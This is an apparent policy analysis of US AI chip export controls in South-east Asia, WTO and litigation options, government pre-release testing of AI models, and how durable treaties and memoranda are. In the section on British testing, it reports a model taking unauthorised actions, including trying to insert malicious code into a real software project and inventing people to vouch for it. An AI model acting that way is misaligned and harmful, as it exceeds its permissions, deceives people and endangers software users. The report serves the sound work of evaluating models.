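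Pax Silica is a political grouping that does not promise its members chips. Its members want to build supply chains that do not depend on China, from minerals to finished data centres, and to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands. The United Arab Emirates, Qatar and India joined in early 2026. Singapore signed at the start, but less than a year later the United States named it as a country from which too many chips go missing. This does not strictly conflict with Singapore's membership, since the declaration commits members to protecting technology. But membership does not guarantee that a country can keep buying chips on the same terms.

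### A data centre in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company runs a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The company has 4,000 H100 chips. It rents half of them to a Beijing company that trains language models and the rest to Malaysian banks. It has also ordered 4,000 more chips.

| | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the new chips | In practice, no US licence needed | Licence needed, even if only Malaysian banks use them |
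| Renting 2,000 chips to the Beijing company | Outside US export law, according to the bureau's old opinions | Licence needed by 17 February 2027, because the chips exceed the threshold more than twofold |
| Identifying customers | No duty under Malaysian law, though Nvidia asks its partners for some information | The company must check who owns and controls its customers |
| Running chips it already has for the banks | Allowed | Allowed |

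The company's earlier freedom was never very secure. It depended on the two old opinions about remote computing and on the bureau's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which formally still required a licence for chips going almost anywhere. The bureau now also makes claims about whether earlier data centre projects with Chinese customers were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". An operator that followed its lawyers' advice in 2025 could have to defend that decision in 2027.

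*Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips but has required permits for American ones to leave the country since July 2025. Malaysia's rules did not require data centres to say who used the chips. Industry sources estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity served the Chinese market. Nvidia told its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. The Johor company would have met Nvidia's limit by moving a few dozen chips from its Beijing customer to the banks, but to avoid needing a licence under the new rule, it would have to take back more than 1,200.

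The company can therefore apply for a licence, shrink the Beijing contract to about 750 chips, show that the customer only recommends products or videos, or continue as before and risk never receiving another American chip. Shrinking the contract is probably the safest option, but the company would lose most of the rent and still need a licence for the new chips.

Financing became scarce before the rule existed. On 13 November, three days before the announcement, bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stopped because lenders expected American controls. Shares in YTL Power, whose data centre business is one of Nvidia's partners, had lost an eighth of their value that week as investors worried about its links with Megaspeed. Lenders need to believe that chips will keep arriving for years, so a rumour about export rules can stop a legal project.

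Opinions differ on how bad the damage will be. In Mustaffa (2026), *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, a former manager of a Malaysian data centre project says that up to half of the capacity already under contract in South-east Asia "may not happen". A property consultant in the same article thinks investors have become more selective but have not left. The second view seems more likely to hold for Malaysia as a whole, because American companies are exempt from the country licence and the United States is Malaysia's largest foreign investor. It seems less likely to hold for a Malaysian-owned company with a large Chinese customer. China's commerce ministry has also warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), so operators that drop Chinese customers may face trouble from Beijing.

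The company cannot expect much protection from its own government. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that on 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged operators to comply with the US rules. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia was still asking Washington to explain the licences and the limits on serving third parties.

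Six days later the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, including its Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix. Johari had said earlier that month that there was no credible evidence against Speedmatrix. The Malaysian ministry then directed that data centres not host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. An American blacklist mainly restricts supplies of American technology, so this directive probably went further than US law required.

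The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has since agreed to an American condition that US companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States, but refused the same restriction for Chinese companies. This concession covers chips made in Malaysia, whereas the Johor company needs chips from abroad. Anwar told parliament that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, which suggests that he may have little room to bargain.

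### Where could the company sue?

The company has several places to complain, but none is promising:

- In a US federal court, it would face the limits on reviewing export controls that Congress has imposed, and as a foreign company operating abroad it could not rely on constitutional rights. An American chip seller or cloud company would make a better claimant, but American cloud companies benefit from the exemption and may prefer to keep it.
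- The Commerce Department lets applicants appeal if it refuses a licence. The appeal goes to a senior official in the same department, who is unlikely to question the rule itself.
- A Malaysian court cannot annul an American regulation, and states are normally immune from foreign lawsuits over their official acts. The company could sue a supplier that failed to deliver. But the supplier would reply that American law forbade the delivery, and contracts for advanced chips usually allow for this.
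- Investment arbitration lets some foreign investors sue governments directly under a treaty. It protects investments in the country that the investor sues, and this company invested in Malaysia.

The company's Chinese customer might in turn sue the company for breaking their rental contract. The outcome would depend on how the contract dealt with changes in export law. The American rule could therefore lead to a lot of litigation in which nobody can challenge the rule itself.

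### Why trade law offers little

Only governments can bring cases at the World Trade Organization (WTO), so the company would have to persuade Malaysia to act for it. Malaysia would appear to have a good case. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods, generally forbids members to restrict exports, expressly including through licences. It also requires members to treat each other equally, and the November rule singles out five countries.

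A WTO ruling has led a government to lift export restrictions before. The United States, the EU and Japan complained about China's limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. China lost the case in 2014 and abolished its quotas the following year. But China had defended the quotas as conservation measures, and the WTO had a working appeals body at the time, which it no longer has.

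The United States would invoke Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include a war or "other emergency in international relations" and trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military. The American government has long maintained that each country judges this for itself and that a WTO panel can only note that the country has invoked the exception.

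Panels, the groups of experts who decide WTO cases, disagree. The first ruling came in April 2019, after Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. The panel decided that it could check whether an emergency existed. If one did, Russia could largely define its own security interests and choose its response, as long as it acted in good faith and the restrictions were plausibly connected to the emergency. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine obviously qualified as an emergency.

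In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium that Trump had justified on security grounds during his first term. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged the tariffs, and the panels found no emergency serious enough to excuse them. Later that month, another panel rejected the same defence for an American rule that goods from Hong Kong must carry the label "China".

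Malaysia would still have a harder case than Norway did. The United States could base its claim of an emergency on its rivalry with China, rather than its relations with Malaysia, and argue that chips passing through Malaysia help the Chinese military. The rule's references to weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage help support this argument. Malaysia could reply that tense relations are not yet an emergency, as the panel in the Hong Kong case held, and that a licence for chips serving only Malaysian banks has little to do with China. The second argument is stronger, but a panel that accepted the emergency might defer to Washington on the rest.

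Even a clear victory at the WTO would probably have no legal effect. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A panel's ruling does not become binding while an appeal is pending, so a losing country can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing. The United States did this with the steel and Hong Kong rulings in January 2023. Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil are among the members that have agreed to use arbitration instead of the Appellate Body, but the United States is not.

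China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, two months after the United States imposed its first broad restrictions on sales of advanced chips to Chinese customers. The United States replied that national security was not a suitable subject for WTO dispute settlement. Three years later, China had still not asked for a panel. It may have wanted mainly to put its objection on record, since a panel would have taken at least a year and the United States could then have blocked the result by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases.

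A bilateral trade treaty may not help more. Singapore has had a free trade agreement with the United States since 2004, but the agreement also has a broad security exception and did not keep Singapore off the November list. If Malaysia won at the WTO and the ruling somehow became binding, the strongest remedy would be permission to raise tariffs on American goods. Higher tariffs would not get the Johor company its 4,000 chips, and they could prompt Washington to carry out its threat of import restrictions.

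## Can shared evaluations of AI models rest on informal agreements?

Informal agreements work well enough for sharing test methods, but they are a weak basis for access to unreleased models. Governments cooperate on testing mostly through memoranda and voluntary promises, which contain little that a court could strike down. But in September 2026 American companies reportedly kept new models from British testers, and Britain had no legal right to access them.

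### What testers share

Access before release matters most, because the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. Testers often need more access than paying customers get, because they learn little about how well a model could hack if it refuses every question about hacking. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the US standards agency NIST, says that developers frequently provide models with reduced or no safeguards.

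Governments also share methods, such as test questions, scoring rules and the software that runs the tests. They can exchange results, including flaws that a developer has not yet fixed. The most sensitive material is classified knowledge, which a tester may need to judge whether a model's advice on a weapon would work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, can therefore run tests in classified settings with specialists from other agencies.

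### A memorandum of intentions

The United States and Britain signed a memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024. The official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), lists what their two testing institutes "intend to" do:

- develop a shared approach to evaluations
- test at least one publicly accessible model together
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information, as far as national laws and contracts allow.

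The institutes soon acted on it. *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) identifies the first real signs of collaboration as a joint test of an Anthropic model and an international exercise that the two institutes led with Singapore. The uncertainty in the title was partly about the American institute's future.

That institute survived, but both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, the British one in favour of "security". Both countries have also changed government since the signing, though neither government appears to have ended the memorandum. Both institutes reviewed Fable 5 before its release in June 2026, according to CEPA, an American think tank. That is good evidence that both still had access, but it does not show whether they exchanged their findings.

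### The network and its three joint tests

The wider International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In its mission statement (2024), the network planned joint tests and shared approaches to interpreting them, but qualified each of its four priorities with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

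In the first joint test, American, British and Singaporean teams ran three public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the teams' scores on school maths problems initially differed by more than five percentage points. The teams compared code and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American team's 96.4%.

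On a reading test, the Americans scored the same model at 82.7% and the British at 73.3%, largely because the Americans had given it more detailed instructions. Governments that exchange only scores could therefore disagree about a model just because they tested it differently.

The second exercise covered ten languages. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and tested them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Safeguards were slightly weaker in languages other than English, and those against jailbreaks were the weakest.

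In the third exercise, the institutes tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how two unnamed models handled 156 tasks per language involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the smaller one in about 23%. These figures overstate the danger because some failures were technical rather than harmful, such as being unable to use a tool for an innocent task. The institutes also tried using two AI models as judges, which disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute.

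The United States did not take part in the second or third exercise, but it stayed in the network. It hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego that confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that Britain would coordinate the group.

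The new name fits a narrower aim. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American agency NIST says it will "advocate for U.S. interests" and high standards of measurement in the network. The network finished its first guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers existing automated tests. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, most issues specific to agents, and the interpretation of results, which the founders had hoped to align.

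This work is useful and fairly secure. Anyone can download most of the models known to have been in the joint tests, so the institutes could continue even if every American developer stopped cooperating. But they would learn little about the most capable models before their public release.

### What companies have promised

Institutes get access to unreleased models through separate agreements with the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American ones in August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding. The government has since renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

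Britain has published one of its own agreements in full. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company will give the British institute "priority technical access" to its most advanced models. The text does not define priority or set a deadline for handing over a model. The memorandum lasts 36 months, until about December 2028, but it is "voluntary, not legally binding", so either side can stop earlier without breaking the law.

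The system seemed to be working in the summer of 2026. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July that the institute was getting recent leading models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He did not rule out making such tests compulsory later.

### Did the June order cut off British testers?

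It very probably did, because its ban on foreign nationals covered British civil servants in London. No exception for allied testers has come to light. The British government asked the White House for one the following weekend, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

Some American agencies also lost access. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter. If analysts at America's signals intelligence agency lost the model, British testers probably did too. But Anthropic announced only that it had disabled the models for customers, and the British institute might have had a separate connection.

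The controls ended on 30 June, and the institute was testing Mythos 5 by 25 July. Neither government seems to have announced when or on what terms the institute's access resumed. The terms were generous, since the testers could connect the model to the internet and switch off Anthropic's filters against hacking.

Those tests also showed why foreign access can worry a developer. Over four days the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, the model tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and invented people to vouch for it. The institute found no resulting harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later recreated the situation and found that the model often attacked even when it said, in answer to a direct question, that the attack would harm real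 people. A developer could conclude from this that it should restrict outside testers, or that it needs them.

### A second interruption, without an order

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, citing the Financial Times, says that comparable American organisations did get it. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. Later that month, OpenAI was reportedly holding back a new model too (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

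| Model | Did British testers get it before release? |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Unclear, but they were testing it by late July |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | No, according to the Financial Times |
| GPT-6 Astra, at about the same time | Yes |
| New OpenAI and Anthropic models, late September | Reportedly not |

On 12 October Narayan said that the institute would keep its early access. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, attributes the interruption to a White House hold. That makes the September interruption look less like a commercial decision by two companies, although Anthropic had not publicly explained why it withheld Mythos 5.1. Britain apparently regained access within weeks, but through a new assurance that is no more enforceable than the old one.

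Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, had called any British strategy that relies on the testing institute for more than two years "unserious". The October assurance weakens his case a little, but his underlying point still holds because the American government can stop the institute's most important work without breaking any agreement.

### Export law, trade secrets and secrecy

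Ordinary export law is a manageable obstacle. A British tester on secondment in Washington who only sends prompts to a model probably receives no controlled technology. If the developer shows the tester source code or unpublished details of how the model works, that can count as a deemed export to Britain, and the developer must check whether it needs a licence. Much civilian technology can go to Britain without one, but another letter like the one in June could impose a licence requirement overnight.

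Trade secret protections limit what the institutes can tell each other. The US-UK memorandum makes sharing subject to contracts, so an agreement between a developer and CAISI could stop CAISI from sharing its results with the UK institute. American law also makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority. The simplest solution is for the developer to consent to sharing or give both institutes the model directly, but either way the company decides how much the two governments can learn from each other about its product.

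Classified results are harder to share with the whole network. Britain, Canada and Australia exchange intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance, but Kenya, Japan and the EU are not members. Even unclassified details can be too dangerous to share. In a paper summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold jailbreak techniques and test questions on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. This seems sensible, though another government cannot fully check a result without the questions.

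Freedom-of-information law, by contrast, favours disclosure, and it lets outsiders take disputes to court. The British institute is part of a government department, so anyone may request its records. The department can refuse in order to protect confidential information, commercial interests, national security or relations with another state. But some of these grounds require it to weigh the public interest, and a regulator or tribunal can overrule it. In the United States, a requester can sue in federal court, though exemptions protect classified material and confidential business information.

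A journalist is therefore more likely to bring a claim than a chip maker or a foreign government. A successful claim would not end the cooperation, but developers might share less information if they expected a tribunal to publish it.

### The EU can demand access

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents about general-purpose AI models and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts these published powers with the voluntary American preview, which covers new models above a classified threshold.

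Under Article 92 of the act, the AI Office can evaluate a model only when the documents are not enough to judge whether a company complies with the law, or to investigate serious risks at EU level. The Commission can then require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a company that refuses. The fine can reach 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge it in the EU courts.

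This power is less useful for catching problems before release. The act mainly regulates models offered in the EU, so a developer that launches in America first could argue that the AI Office has nothing to evaluate yet. RUSI also notes that developers are wary of the AI Office because it is a regulator. A British tester who finds a dangerous flaw can only report it, whereas the AI Office might use it as evidence for a fine. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September only after months of talks.

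### What if an American order forbids it?

A company given conflicting orders by the two governments would probably obey the American one. If the Commerce Department prohibited foreign access to a model and the AI Office demanded it, the company would risk criminal penalties at home for granting access and a fine in Europe for refusing. The AI Act has no express exception for a company whose own government forbids it to cooperate. But the Commission must set fines proportionately, and the company could fairly argue that it had no real choice but to refuse.

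The EU has faced this problem over American sanctions on Iran. An EU regulation forbids European companies to comply with some of those sanctions. Telekom Deutschland, a German phone company whose parent group did about half of its business in the United States, nevertheless ended its contracts with Iran's Bank Melli in 2018. In December 2021 the Court of Justice held that the ban applied, but that national judges must consider whether enforcing it would cost the company too much. An American AI developer has even more to lose in the United States, and the AI Act does not ban companies from obeying foreign orders.

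The Commission can also threaten to restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. This puts little pressure on the company when the American order stops all European use, as it did in June, because the company has no European sales left to protect. If the order barred only foreign testers while sales continued, the company would have a strong reason to ask Washington for a licence.

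The AI Office might also be able to work around an order worded like the one in June. It can appoint independent experts, and that order covered only foreign nationals, so American experts could in principle run the tests in the United States and send back the scores. The Commerce Department could prevent this by restricting the results as well. The AI Office can therefore make refusal expensive, but it cannot compel testing of a model in an American data centre.

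### Does informality protect cooperation?

The best argument for informality is that the joint work has already outlasted two changes of government. Officials could rename institutes, rewrite company agreements and drop awkward topics without a parliament's approval. A 2024 treaty that committed its parties to "safety" might well have become a target for the Trump administration. A memorandum also contains almost nothing for a court to annul, and developers may be more candid with testers who cannot punish them.

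But the American government has been a greater threat to shared evaluations than the courts. Both interruptions in 2026 began with it, and an informal agreement offers no protection against its actions. The White House itself takes the risk of losing access seriously. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, a presidential memorandum issued in June 2026, a week before the Anthropic order, told American agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system their missions relied on.

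Critics of the British system want cooperation to be a legal duty. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote after the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". A British law could require developers to submit models before selling them in Britain. This would be effective against a company that simply preferred not to cooperate, though the company might delay its British launch. If the law clashed with an American order, it would face the same conflict as the AI Act.

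Informality also makes an interruption harder to contest. Anthropic or its customers could at least challenge the June letter, because it was an official act with legal consequences. If the September hold was only a request, like the one that limited GPT-5.6, there may have been no order for a judge to review and no promise that Britain could enforce.

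## Which legal forms last, and what would make an AI agreement harder to undo?

Agreements based on a statute have lasted best, although Congress has stripped some of those of their effect too. Treaties protect partner countries less than people often assume, because American presidents have withdrawn from many without asking the Senate. In Europe, judges and members of parliament have stopped three data agreements with the United States and Canada. The time it took to replace them depended mostly on how urgently both sides wanted a new agreement.

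### Three European agreements that failed at first

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States required airlines flying there to give its authorities electronic access to their reservation records. EU data protection law restricted such transfers, so in May 2004 the European Commission declared that the American customs agency protected the data adequately, and the Council of the EU approved an agreement with the United States. The European Parliament sued to annul both decisions.

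Parliament won on 30 May 2006 because the EU's data protection directive did not cover transfers for public security. The Commission therefore could not use the directive to approve these transfers, and the Council could not base an agreement on it (*The Court annuls the Council decision concerning the conclusion of an agreement*, Court of Justice of the European Communities, 2006). The judges did not rule on Parliament's argument that the deal violated fundamental rights, including privacy. Mendez, in *Passenger Name Record Agreement*, connects the case with the EU's "pillar structure" of the time, which put market rules and police cooperation under separate procedures.

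The judges let the Commission's decision stand until 30 September 2006, because the agreement would stay in force for 90 days after either side gave notice to end it. Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield got no grace period, perhaps partly because neither was a treaty with a notice clause.

Negotiators missed the September deadline by about a week and then agreed on a temporary replacement under the rules for police cooperation, which gave Parliament even less influence. A longer-term agreement followed in July 2007. It protected passengers less than the deal Parliament had successfully challenged, letting the Americans keep passenger data for up to 15 years instead of three and a half.

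The bank data agreement failed for political reasons. SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries payment messages between banks. The US Treasury had been searching a copy of SWIFT's database for signs of terrorist financing. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth explains in *European Parliament Rejects the SWIFT Agreement* that SWIFT then moved that copy from the United States to Europe. The Treasury therefore needed Europe's consent to continue searching it.

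The Council approved a temporary SWIFT agreement with the US on 30 November 2009. Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament, points out that this was one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave Parliament a vote on such deals. The agreement took effect on 1 February 2010 and was meant to last nine months, according to DW's *SWIFT rejected* (2010). Parliament rejected it ten days later by 378 votes to 196, which made it legally void, as Statewatch reports in *European Parliament votes down SWIFT agreement with the USA*.

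A new version was in force by 1 August. It required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request for data, and it allowed an EU official in Washington to block individual searches. The United States accepted these conditions because it wanted the data, and most European governments also wanted it to have the data.

The third agreement, on sending passenger data to Canada, took far longer to repair. The EU and Canada signed it in 2014, and the EU court rejected it in Opinion 1/15 in July 2017. Kuner (2017), in *Data Protection, Data Transfers, and International Agreements*, calls the opinion the court's most important ruling on international data protection since Schrems I.

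The Court of Justice of the European Union (2017) accepted the basic idea of sending every passenger's data to Canada. It objected to particular provisions:

- Canada could receive sensitive details, such as a passenger's religion or health, without a solid reason.
- It could keep everyone's data for up to five years, even after they had left and nothing suggested that they were dangerous.
- Officials could use the data during a passenger's stay without prior approval from a court or an independent body.

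The judges also listed the changes that would make other provisions acceptable, but the two sides did not sign a revised agreement until October 2024. Neither was in much of a hurry, because Canada was still receiving passenger data under commitments left over from an older deal.

On the day of the opinion, the Dutch member of parliament Sophie in 't Veld said that the agreements with the United States on passenger and bank data could now face challenges too (Corder 2017, *EU court*). Neither appears to have been struck down since. An agreement with a serious legal weakness can last for years if nobody entitled to challenge it does so.

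### Can a court check an agreement in advance?

The EU's Court of Justice can review an international agreement before the EU concludes it. A member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission may ask the court whether the agreement complies with the EU treaties. If the court finds a conflict, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the member states revise the treaties. American federal courts cannot give this kind of advance ruling because they decide only actual disputes.

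Asking for the court's opinion first exposes legal problems before anyone has made a promise. If the court instead annuls an EU decision approving an agreement, the EU may still owe the other country what it promised, as it did for 90 days in the American passenger case.

But asking for an opinion does not stop the Council from going ahead. Parliament requested one on the American passenger agreement in April 2004. The Council concluded the agreement the next month without waiting for the opinion, so Parliament withdrew its request and sued instead.

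The procedure also covers only international agreements, so nobody could have requested an opinion on Privacy Shield, which was an adequacy decision. A favourable opinion could become outdated if the other country later changed its laws, as may already have happened to the General Court's approval of the Data Privacy Framework.

### Agreements that rest on a statute

The US-UK agreement under the CLOUD Act is an executive agreement that Congress authorised in advance. It lets British investigators order data directly from American companies, and lets American investigators do the same with British companies. Without it, American law would generally forbid a company to give foreign police the content of someone's messages. The two governments signed it in October 2019. Congress did not block it within the 180 days allowed, and it took effect in October 2022.

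The US-UK CLOUD Act agreement came under strain in January 2025, when Britain secretly ordered Apple to give investigators a way into encrypted backups, including those of users in other countries. Britain issued the order under its own surveillance law, not the agreement. The CLOUD Act bars such agreements from requiring companies to be able to decrypt data, but it does not prevent a partner country from imposing that requirement separately. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British customers in February.

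Some members of Congress wanted to end the agreement, and doing so takes only a month's notice. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Press reports in October described a new order limited to British users.

Britain had good reason to compromise because it used the agreement far more than the United States did. By October 2024, British agencies had sent American companies more than 20,000 requests under it, while American agencies had sent British companies 63. Washington could therefore use the threat of ending the agreement much more effectively than London could. An AI agreement would probably have the same imbalance, since a country that depends on American chips cannot credibly threaten to stop receiving them.

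Nuclear cooperation agreements have a much longer record. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the United States must have such an agreement with a country before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel there. The act lists the safeguards each agreement needs. Congress gets 90 days of continuous session to review an agreement, and companies then apply for licences for individual exports. A similar law could work for model weights, with Congress setting the conditions and officials applying them to each case.

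But the nuclear agreements also show that Congress can block the trade an agreement allows without changing its text. In 1963 the United States promised to supply fuel for the Indian reactors at Tarapur for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress passed a law requiring customers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection. India refused, the American deliveries stopped, and France took over the supply in the early 1980s. The agreement with China took effect in 1985, but Congress required the president to certify several things before exports could begin, and no president did so until 1998.

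### How American presidents leave agreements

The US Constitution explains how to make a treaty but not how to leave one. According to *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, Congress and the president generally shared the decision to leave in the 19th century. A president first acted alone in 1899, and this became normal during the 20th century.

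US courts have avoided deciding whether a president can end a treaty without Congress's approval. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed Senator Barry Goldwater's challenge to President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, but no opinion won a majority. In 2002 a lower court dismissed a similar challenge to President George W. Bush's withdrawal from a treaty on missile defence.

Congress has tried to make leaving treaties harder. In 2019 it required the president to give it 120 days' notice before leaving the Open Skies treaty, which let members make unarmed observation flights over each other's territory. In 2020 President Trump told the other members that the United States was leaving, but he had not given Congress that notice. The Justice Department argued that the requirement was unconstitutional because the decision belonged to the president alone.

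In 2023 Congress prohibited presidents from leaving NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. This appears to be the first ban of its kind. The Congressional Research Service thinks judges might now be more willing to decide a case about withdrawal, because the president would be defying a statute. But whoever sued would need to show that the withdrawal harmed them personally, and members of Congress have often failed to show this in foreign policy cases.

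In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it was leaving more than 60 international organisations and agreements, including the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously in 1992. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, expect the climate withdrawal to stand because Congress has not objected and courts are reluctant to intervene.

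They also argue that a future president could rejoin the convention on the basis of the 1992 vote. The United States might then be back in both the convention and the Paris Agreement on climate change within 120 days of a new president taking office. Rejoining so easily would help the new president, but repeated exits and returns make it hard for other countries to plan. The United States has already joined and left the Paris Agreement twice.

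### Why a treaty may not help in an American court

United States courts might not enforce a treaty even while the country remains in it. José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. Nobody had told him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified of his arrest, a right guaranteed by a treaty the United States had ratified. Mexico took his case and others to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. In 2004 the court ruled that 51 Mexicans were entitled to have their convictions and sentences reviewed. President Bush then instructed state courts to comply.

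In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to follow an International Court of Justice ruling that required review of José Medellín's conviction and sentence. Texas executed him that August. A treaty can bind the United States internationally without being law that American judges apply. Judges apply it only if Congress has passed a law to implement it or the treaty itself shows that it is meant to take effect directly. The president cannot replace that law with an instruction.

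The same could happen with chips. Suppose the Senate approved a treaty in which the United States promised Japan a steady supply, and the Commerce Department later refused a licence to a Japanese buyer. If Congress had never written the promise into export law, an American judge would probably uphold the refusal. Japan could turn to an international court only if the United States had accepted that court's authority. In March 2005, a week after his instruction to the states, Bush withdrew the United States from the protocol that had allowed Mexico to bring its case.

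Medellín's case also limits a president who wants to keep a treaty promise. If a treaty required American developers to store their weights securely, but neither the treaty nor a statute made this a duty under domestic law, the president could not enforce it merely by citing the treaty.

### Three thousand agreements without legal force

Most of what the United States has promised its partners on AI is not legally binding, and it increasingly deals with other countries this way. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) collected more than 3,000 non-binding American agreements from about three decades in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*. Over 800 were joint statements, usually issued after meetings. More than 2,400 were formal documents, such as memoranda, from 34 agencies.

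The researchers had to file 23 freedom-of-information requests and sue three departments to get even this collection, and it is still incomplete. The Defense Department alone identified 6,000 documents that might be relevant, but had released only several hundred by the time the researchers finished.

Binding agreements have become rarer over the same period. President Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, while President Obama sent about five. Obama's Secretary of State, John Kerry, told Congress in 2015 that getting a treaty through the Senate had become "physically impossible".

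A non-binding agreement is much quicker to make than a binding one. An agency needs the State Department's approval before negotiating a binding agreement and again before concluding it. An official at the Federal Trade Commission described the process for a non-binding one as sending an email and getting a reply that might suggest changing "shall" to "intend to".

The agreements are also easy to leave. About 65% of the formal ones have a clause on termination or withdrawal, although either side could lawfully leave without one. Only 24% mention how to settle disputes.

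Bradley and colleagues think nonbinding agreements work well when both sides gain from cooperating and either can stop if the other does, as when two agencies exchange information. A binding agreement may be better when one side has to pay first and rely on the other to perform later. By this reasoning, a memorandum is adequate for comparing test methods, but it is a poor basis for a country to spend billions on a data centre in the expectation of receiving chips for the next ten years.

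The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how exposed such a country would be. Obama made the deal non-binding because Congress would probably have rejected it, and lifted sanctions using waivers that existing laws allowed. Trump left the deal in 2018 and restored the sanctions. *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, by the Congressional Research Service, notes that domestic law allowed this even if it violated international law.

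But Congress can give a non-binding agreement some force. The Kimberley Process is an international scheme to stop trade in diamonds that finance wars, and its founding declaration is not legally binding. In 2003 Congress passed a law that generally bans imports of rough diamonds from outside the scheme. A president could stop attending the scheme's meetings but would need Congress to repeal the law.

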